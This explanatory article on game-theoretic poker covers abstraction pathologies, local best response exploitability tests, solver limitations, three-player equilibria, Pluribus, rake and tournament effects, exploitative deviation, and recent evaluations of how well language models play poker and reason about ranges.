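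In March 2026, all the general-purpose language models that Provost and colleagues tested lost to GTO Wizard AI. The best of them, GPT-5.3, lost 0.16 big blinds per hand over 5,000 hands. The models seemed to choose an action for each hand without considering the rest of their range. For example, GPT-5.3 re-raised before the flop only with its best hands, so its opponent could infer from a re-raise that it held one of them. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so a player who did could probably have won more from them.

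### Merging hands, rounding bets and forgetting cards

Before DeepStack and Libratus, the strongest programs mostly made direct use of strategies computed for an abstraction of the game. They saved memory by dropping information without keeping the ranges that would have made that information unnecessary. Claudico's bluffs without a spade came from merging hands in this way.

Rounding bets creates a different weakness. Suppose a program has strategies only for bets of half the pot and the full pot. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) describes a common rule that rounds a bet to whichever known size is closer as a ratio. With a pot of 100 on the river, the rule rounds a bet of 70 down to 50 and a bet of 71 up to 100.

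If the program calls at the minimum defence frequency for the rounded bet, it calls 67% of the time against a bet of 70 but 50% against 71. An opponent can then bluff with 71, which earns 14.5 on average, and bet 70 with winning hands, which earns an average of 46.7 from calls instead of the correct 41.2. On earlier streets, the program also gets the pot wrong, recording 300 instead of 242 after it calls 71.

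Forgetting earlier cards can leave the abstract game without an equilibrium. Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues give an example in *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*. The first player picks left or right and tells the second player, who can either stop and lose 1 or continue. If the second player continues, they forget the pick and have to name it, winning 2 if right and losing 10 if wrong.

The second player can avoid wrong answers by always stopping after left and answering "right" otherwise, or the other way round. A first player who knows which plan the second player is using can always make them stop and lose 1, and no other strategy guarantees the second player more. But if the first player's strategy is announced before the second player chooses, the second player can average at least +1/2 by picking the better plan. The payoff each player can guarantee therefore depends on who announces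 first, which the minimax theorem rules out when players remember everything.

Forgetting can still help in practice, because it frees memory for a more detailed view of the current hand. In no-limit hold'em, Waugh and colleagues tested a program that forgot how it had grouped its hand on earlier streets. It won 134 ± 64 thousandths of a big blind per hand against a program that remembered and had a strategy about five times as large. In limit hold'em, forgetting made almost no difference by itself. These were matches between programs, so they don't measure exploitability.

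More recent work tries to restore some of the lost history. *KrwEmd* (2025) argues that programs that discard all earlier cards group significantly different hands together, and *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) calls this a critical limitation of the standard methods.

### Local best response

The top three programs in the 2016 computer poker competition finished within about 0.017 big blinds per hand of one another. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) showed that such programs could have similar results and still be very far from equilibrium.

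They used a simple opponent called local best response, or LBR. It can look up the program's strategy for every hand, so it always knows the program's exact range. At each decision, it assumes that nobody will bet again after its next action. Let P be the pot, m the cost of calling and p the chance of winning at showdown. Compared with folding, a call is worth

pP − (1 − p)m.

If LBR raises by a, the program folds with probability f, and LBR beats the remaining hands with probability p′, the raise is worth

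fP + (1 − f)[p′(P + a) − (1 − p′)(m + a)].

LBR takes whichever action is worth most. It is a legal strategy, so a true best response must win at least as much. LBR's average winnings are therefore a lower limit on the most an opponent can win.

Because LBR ignores later betting, it often bets too early. A best response to a player who always calls is to wait for the last card and go all-in with the better hands, which wins about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR wins only 34 if it may bet from the start, but 49 if it has to check and call until the turn. The last two columns below use the same restriction. The figures are thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the final row comes from Moravčík and colleagues:

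| Program | LBR can only fold or call | LBR can also bet the pot or all-in | LBR has 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean, 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot, 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1, 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| No merged hands, few bet sizes | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |

Each of the four competition programs lost more than 3,000 in at least one test, when folding every hand would have lost only 750. Most of their losses came from merging hands. LBR still won 4,789 against Hyperborean 2014 when it used only bets that the program had strategies for, so the program never had to round a bet.

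The program in the fifth row kept every hand separate but was built with only two bet sizes, the pot and all-in, and played with smaller stacks of 100 big blinds. LBR lost to the program when limited to those sizes but won 2,403 when allowed others. Rounding bets at random between neighbouring sizes reduced this only to 1,981 ± 224.

LBR's failure to beat DeepStack is encouraging but doesn't prove that DeepStack is close to equilibrium, because LBR can also lose to a program that is exploitable. It lost 536 to the fifth program in a test where a full best response, limited to the same bets, would have won 90.

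### When more detail makes a strategy worse

A more detailed abstraction ought to give a strategy that is harder to exploit, but Waugh and colleagues found many exceptions. They solved abstractions of Leduc hold'em and measured exploitability in the full game. In each row, both players have the same abstraction, and the figures are thousandths of a small bet per hand:

| Version | What the abstraction keeps | Exploitability |
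|---|---|---|
| Limit | King separate, Jack and Queen merged | 272.2 |
| Limit | All three cards separate | 359.9 |
| No-limit | All-in bets only | 238.0 |
| No-limit | Pot-sized and all-in bets | 373.3 |
| No-limit | Half-pot, pot, double-pot and all-in bets | 94.0 |

Both abstractions of the limit game record only whether the shared card makes a pair. Separating the Jack from the Queen made the strategy more exploitable. In the no-limit game, adding a pot-sized bet also increased exploitability, but adding two more bet sizes then reduced it by three quarters.

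A more detailed abstraction can produce a worse strategy, as a small example shows. A player chooses between A and B, and the opponent's two most damaging replies are c and d. A earns 8 against c and 0 against d, while B earns 5 against c and 6 against d. Suppose the abstraction leaves out A and gives the opponent only c. The player has to choose B, which earns at least 5 in the full game. If a more detailed abstraction includes A but still leaves out d, the solution changes to A, because A earns 8 against c. In the full game, the opponent replies with d and the player earns 0.

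The extra option lets the player exploit a weakness that only the abstract opponent has. Waugh and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the opponent's side of the game is unabstracted. In limit Leduc, a player who couldn't see their own card until the shared card arrived was exploitable for 219.3 when their strategy was solved against an unrestricted opponent. A player who could see everything was exploitable for 491.0 when their strategy was solved against an opponent who registered only whether the shared card made a pair.

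### What a solver's answer depends on

A person studying a hand with a conventional commercial solver enters the shared cards, the pot, the stacks, a range for each player and the bet sizes each may use. The solver then approximates an equilibrium of that game. The calculation leaves out the earlier bets because the ranges are supposed to represent them.

The solver's answer can change sharply with the ranges the user enters. In Basic Endgame with a pot-sized bet, the caller should call half the time if 65% of the bettor's range is winning hands, but always fold if 68% is. The right figure depends on how the players bet on earlier streets, so the solver can't calculate it. Even with the right ranges, the solution has the weakness of unsafe solving.

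The choice of bet sizes matters in the same way. Suppose the bettor has a winning hand half the time, the pot is 100, and the user limits the solver to a bet of 100. In the solver's solution, which is correct for that bet, the caller calls half the time. If a real opponent bets 200 and the caller still calls half the time, each winning hand earns an average of 200. The opponent then averages 100 per deal without bluffing, compared with 83 if the caller responds correctly.

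Solvers usually report how far their solution is from equilibrium, but this measures only what an opponent could gain within the game the user entered. The fifth program in the LBR table was exploitable for 0.09 big blinds per hand when the opponent was limited to the program's own set of bet sizes, and for at least 2.403 when the opponent could use other sizes.

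## Where the guarantee ends: more players, weak opponents and human limits

Even an exact solution of heads-up hold'em would not protect a player at a table of six. With two players, any money one gives up goes to the other, and the guarantee depends on this. With three players, the money that one opponent gives up can go to the other opponent instead.

### Three-player Kuhn poker

*A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) adds a third player and a fourth card, which we can call the Ace, to Kuhn's game. Players take turns to check or bet, and after a bet the other two call or fold in order. The rules are otherwise the same.

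Szafron and his co-authors found a large family of equilibria. In all of them, the first player starts by checking every card. The second player then has a choice, and these are two of the options (average results in forty-eighths of an ante per hand):

| What the second player does after a check | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every card | −1 | −1 | +2 |
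| Bets every Ace and a quarter of Jacks and Queens | −1.5 | −1 | +2.5 |

The second player must also call more often with Kings in the second row to keep the strategies in equilibrium. The change doesn't affect the second player's average result, but the first player loses 50% more and the third player gains the difference. The first player can't prevent this by choosing another strategy from the family, because the family contains only one strategy for the first player. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, each player's average result is the same in every equilibrium.

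Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found the same freedom in an even smaller game when the pot is large enough. This freedom could matter in repeated play, since a player could favour one opponent over another without lowering their own expected winnings.

Equilibrium strategies are also no longer interchangeable. Suppose the first two players check, the third bets, the first folds, and the second holds a Queen. A call costs 1 to win 4, so it breaks even if it wins 20% of the time.

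In one equilibrium, the third player bets every Ace and bluffs with half of the Jacks. The first player would have called with an Ace, so two of the remaining deals give the third player an Ace and one gives them a Jack. They bet the Jack only half the time, so the chance that a bet is a bluff is 0.5 / 2.5, or exactly 20%. The second player can therefore call with some Queens without losing anything.

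In another equilibrium, the third player bluffs half the time with a Queen and never with a Jack. If the second player holds the only Queen, a bet from the third player must mean an Ace, so every call loses. Szafron and colleagues give an example in which the second player calls with a Queen one time in eight, as the first equilibrium allows, while the third player bluffs as in the second equilibrium. The second player's average loss rises from 1/48 to 1/32 of an ante, although all three players are using strategies that belong to an equilibrium.

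The second player can avoid this extra loss by betting Jacks and Queens equally often, and the third player gets the best worst-case result by never bluffing with a Jack. But this protection is guaranteed only if the other players also choose strategies from the family. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) uses one of these robust strategies for a computer player, but acknowledges that equilibrium has no theoretical benefits with three players and that modelling the opponents might work better.

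Equilibria are also harder to compute with more than two players. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is no longer guaranteed to converge to one, and no known algorithm finds one quickly in every three-player game. Three-player Kuhn poker has only 48 information sets, but *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes it as far from trivial to analyse.

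### Pluribus

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm reported that their program Pluribus consistently beat strong human players at six-player no-limit hold'em. They had made that their goal and set aside the question of which equilibrium to aim for.

Pluribus computed a blueprint strategy by playing against copies of itself, using a form of CFR that samples hands instead of going through the whole game. This took eight days on a 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During play, it follows the blueprint for most decisions before the flop and computes a more detailed strategy after that. It considers between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision.

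Like the two-player program Modicum, Pluribus stops its calculation before the end of the hand and offers a choice of four strategies for the rest, but Pluribus gives this choice to every player still in the hand. Before acting, it also works out what it would do with any cards it could hold, not just the ones it has. But its calculation starts from the ranges implied by the strategies computed so far, without the opt-out that makes subgame solving safe in two-player games.

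Brown and Sandholm tested it in two formats, adjusting the results for luck. Win rates are in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Format | Hands | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies against Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Five copies against Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |

The first test drew on a pool of 13 professionals, who had each won more than $1 million and played for a share of $50,000. If each chip had been worth a dollar, Pluribus would have won about $5 per hand, according to Facebook AI.

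The evidence that Pluribus was ahead is fairly good, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Brown and Sandholm report a one-sided p-value of 0.028 for the first test, but an ordinary 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97. Each opponent kept the same alias for 12 days, so the professionals could track how each one played. Pluribus's steady results suggest that they didn't find a serious weakness in its play.

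The tests don't show how Pluribus would do against opponents who work together. The professionals were competing for the same prize money, and the copies of Pluribus could not deliberately collude. Pluribus's success shows that these methods can produce very strong play without a guarantee, at least against opponents who act independently.

### Prizes and fees

The guarantee can also fail in a hand between two players if chips don't measure what the players are trying to win. Suppose three players with equal stacks remain in a tournament that pays two equal prizes of 100. One player goes all-in, another folds, and the third must decide whether to call. We can ignore the blinds.

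If the last player folds, all three players still have equal stacks, so each can expect a third of the 200 in prizes, or 66.7. A player who calls gets a prize of 100 by winning the hand and nothing by losing it. The caller therefore needs to win 66.7% of the time to break even in prize money, but only 50% of the time to break even in chips.

After a call, one of the two players in the pot is certain to be eliminated, so together they can expect 100 instead of 133.3. The player who folded gains the other 33.3. The two players' gains and losses in expected prize money therefore don't cancel out, even though their gains and losses in chips do. If only two players remain and are playing for the difference between first and second prize, the game is zero-sum again.

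In cash games, the house usually takes a share of the pot, known as the rake. If it takes a fraction t of the final pot, a caller on the river breaks even by winning with probability

p = b / [(1 − t)(P + 2b)].

With a 5% rake, a player facing a bet of 100 into a pot of 100 must win 35.1% of the time to break even on a call, instead of 33.3%. Because of the rake, two equally good players both lose on average. The guarantee in its usual form also fails, because money that one player gives up may go to the house instead of the opponent.

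### Which mistakes an equilibrium strategy profits from

Even in a two-player zero-sum game, the guarantee doesn't determine how much an equilibrium strategy will win from a weak opponent. Provost and colleagues distinguish expected-value mistakes, which lose money even against an equilibrium strategy, from frequency mistakes, where a player uses the right actions in the wrong proportions. Frequency mistakes lose no money until an opponent adjusts to them.

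In the two-player version of Kuhn's game, calling a bet with the Jack lowers a player's expected winnings. Suppose the second player always makes this call, and the first player uses the equilibrium strategy that bets every King and a third of the Jacks. In one deal out of six, the first player has the King and the second has the Jack, so the second player loses an extra unit by calling. As a result, the first player wins an average of 1/9 of a unit per hand instead of losing 1/18.

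If the first player uses the equilibrium strategy that never bets, the second player can't make this mistake, so the first player still loses 1/18. Both strategies are unexploitable, but only the one that bets gains from this mistake. A second player who bluffs with every Jack or calls with every Queen makes a frequency mistake, which loses nothing against either strategy.

### The case for deviating

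Galfond (2024) argues in *Want to Win in Theory, or in Real Life?* that players should usually exploit such mistakes. In his example, a player bluffs $80 into an $80 pot with a hand that is a correct bluff in a balanced strategy. The bluff loses an average of $64 if the opponent calls 90% of the time, and $16 if the opponent calls 60% of the time.

Basic Endgame shows what the bettor risks by adjusting. Suppose the bettor has a sure winner half the time and bets 100 into a pot of 100, and always bets the winners. The table gives the bettor's average takings:

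| Share of losing hands the bettor bluffs with | Caller calls 60% | Caller calls 90% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (equilibrium) | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| A quarter | 77.5 | 85 | 62.5 |
| None | 80 | 95 | 50 |

A bettor who stops bluffing does worst against an opponent who notices and always folds. If the opponent is either this player or one who calls 60% of the time, stopping could gain 5 or lose 25, so the bettor should stop only when more than five-sixths sure of facing the 60% caller. With a 90% caller instead, the threshold is five-ninths.

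If the read is wrong and the opponent calls half the time, as at equilibrium, not bluffing loses nothing. The danger is that opponents adapt, so Galfond recommends exploiting weaker players aggressively, playing closer to equilibrium against stronger ones, and compromising against those in between. Against a strong professional who seems to bluff too much, he might call 85% of the time instead of the usual 50%, but not 100%. Stopping short of 100% makes the change harder to notice and limits the damage if the opponent responds.

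He also writes that players should almost never bluff against someone who calls just 1% too often on the river. This correctly describes the best response, but changing strategy completely to exploit such a small error may gain little. In the table's game, never bluffing against someone who calls 51% of the time earns only 75.5, a gain of half a unit for a risk of 25.

### Putting a limit on the loss

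Restricted Nash response, which Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced in 2007, makes this compromise systematic. The program builds a model of the opponent, then solves a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free to do anything. At p = 0 the solution is an equilibrium, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. For values in between, the solution earns at least as much against the model as any other strategy that is no more exploitable.

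If the model calls 60% of the time, the bettor in the table bluffs at the equilibrium rate when p is below 5/6 and never bluffs when p is above it. Larger games can have many solutions between these extremes, so a player can choose how much exploitability to accept for a larger profit.

Ganzfried and Sandholm developed a different approach, safe exploitation, for repeated play. A player starts from equilibrium and risks only what the opponent has already lost through mistakes. Winnings from lucky cards don't count. The player can then exploit the opponent and still average at least the value of the game over the whole match. In rock-paper-scissors, no throw loses on average against the equilibrium strategy, so the player never has anything to risk. In Kuhn's game, calling with a Jack is a mistake that gives the other player something to risk.

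Both methods need information about the opponent. Brown and Sandholm note that, outside small games, existing techniques need too many hands to compete with humans' ability to adapt. Pluribus instead plays the same strategy against everyone.

### One perfect street is not enough

Trying to play a fixed equilibrium strategy doesn't make a person unexploitable either. Phil Galfond argues that even a perfect strategy on the flop wouldn't help much if the player made mistakes on the turn and river, as any human would.

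The earlier example with three pot-sized bets shows how bad this can be. The pot is 100, the bettor has a sure winner a quarter of the time, and the equilibrium caller calls each bet half the time. Suppose a caller responds correctly to the first bet but always folds to the second. The bettor can then bet every hand and bet again if called. Half the time the first bet wins 100, and otherwise the second wins a net 200, for an average of 150. The bettor would average 84 against an equilibrium caller. This caller even loses more than one who folds to every first bet, which would give the bettor 100, because the correct first calls put more money in the pot before the fold.

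Galfond considers himself more exploitable in theory than most professionals he plays, but calls himself "a moving target". He says players who try to stay unexploitable may have smaller weaknesses, but they keep them because they won't adjust. A player who keeps adjusting has no guarantee either, and can adjust in the wrong direction against an opponent who reads the changes correctly.

He still recommends studying solvers. He looks for the weakest hand that can make a given bet, rather than memorising that a hand bets 70% of the time. On a board with a king, for example, the solver may bet a pair of kings some of the time and never bet two queens. Players who learn these thresholds can avoid many expected-value mistakes, even if they get the frequencies wrong. They also have a baseline for judging how an opponent deviates.

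Human players follow patterns that an opponent could detect. Wang, Xu and Zhou reported in 2014 that students playing repeated rock-paper-scissors in a laboratory chose their next throw partly according to whether they had just won, lost or tied. At equilibrium, the last result would not affect the next throw. Smith, Levere and Kurtzman found in 2009, using records of online poker, that experienced players typically played less cautiously after losing a big pot. Neither study measures how much an opponent could have won from these habits.

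### Language models at the table

Language models can use the vocabulary of pot odds without estimating an opponent's range. *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker* describes a simulated hand in which three players have already shown strength before the flop. A fourth player holds an ace and a two of different suits, has put in $25, and would have to put in $625 more to call. ChatGPT had this player call because of the "direct odds", although the hand was probably the worst of the four.

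Newer models play much better. In the tests by Provost and colleagues, GPT-4 did worse than a player who folds every hand, and GPT-4o did about the same as one. GPT-5.3 lost far less. In May 2026, *PokerSkill* reported results against the same opponent, GTO Wizard AI, for models with access to a written library of poker strategy. Losses are in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Player | Average loss |
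|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with the strategy library | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with the strategy library | 80 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 132 |
| Strategy library alone, following fixed rules | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 alone | 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 204 |
| Folding every hand | 646 |
| GPT-4 alone | 1,362 |

GPT-5.5 and the library lost the same amount when used separately, but less than half as much when used together. The standard errors for the three results are about 20 to 25, so the improvement is probably real.

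These figures measure only expected-value mistakes, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt. Provost and colleagues also found that the models mix their actions too little, a frequency mistake that doesn't lower their expected winnings against this opponent. GPT-5.3 misread whether its own cards were the same suit in about 2% of hands, which explains some but not all of its losses.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, looked at the reasoning behind such mistakes. They tested eight models against poker programs in Leduc hold'em and limit hold'em. Every model lost to the equilibrium-based programs, though some beat the other programs. Each pairing of model and program played only 100 games, so the exact margins mean little.

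The written reasoning contained errors about hand strength, pot odds and ranges. GPT-4o treated a king and a ten as weak when the hand had about 60% equity. Sometimes the action didn't match the reasoning, as when a small Qwen model correctly concluded that it should fold a ten and a three, then raised. Dai and colleagues graded factual errors with a single score, so their results don't show whether models are better at pot odds than at ranges.

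Sattiraju's *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players* comes closer to separating these skills. It tested seven models on 11,000 decisions from *PokerBench* (2025), which compares a model's action with a solver's. The best model, GPT-5-mini, matched the solver's action 60% of the time, while the worst, Qwen2.5-7B, matched it 27% of the time.

Sattiraju then sorted the decisions into eight groups, including drawing hands that depend on pot odds, bluff-catching, and value betting. Estimating a separate ability for each group predicted a model's answers better than estimating a single overall ability. The models' ranking also changed with the kind of decision. Qwen2.5-7B scored highest where the solver calls, but only because it called almost indiscriminately, and it scored lowest where the solver folds, checks or bets. The eight groups don't include reasoning about ranges, which Sattiraju leaves for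 future work.

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested that reasoning directly, though only with three fairly small models of 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five games, including Kuhn's game and Leduc hold'em. At every decision, the researchers used a separate prompt to ask the model how likely each possibility was for what the opponent was hiding, then compared its answer with the correct probabilities against an equilibrium opponent.

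They measured the error as the amount of probability that would have to move to correct the answer. In Kuhn's game, for example, a second player with the Queen who faces a bet should put the chance that the opponent holds the Jack at 25% and the King at 75%. Someone who ignored the bet would say 50% each, an error of 0.25.

Averaged over the games, the models' errors were between 0.25 and 0.29. Keeping the probabilities from the start of the game would have given errors of 0.17 to 0.23, so updating on the opponent's actions made the models' estimates less accurate on average.

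The models also often failed to act on the probabilities they gave. Their actions were the best response to their own estimates between 39% and 53% of the time, compared with about 37% for random choices. Kingston and colleagues caution that some of the mismatch may come from the wording of the prompts, because the question about hidden cards assumed an unexploitable opponent, while the prompt for choosing an action didn't describe the opponent.
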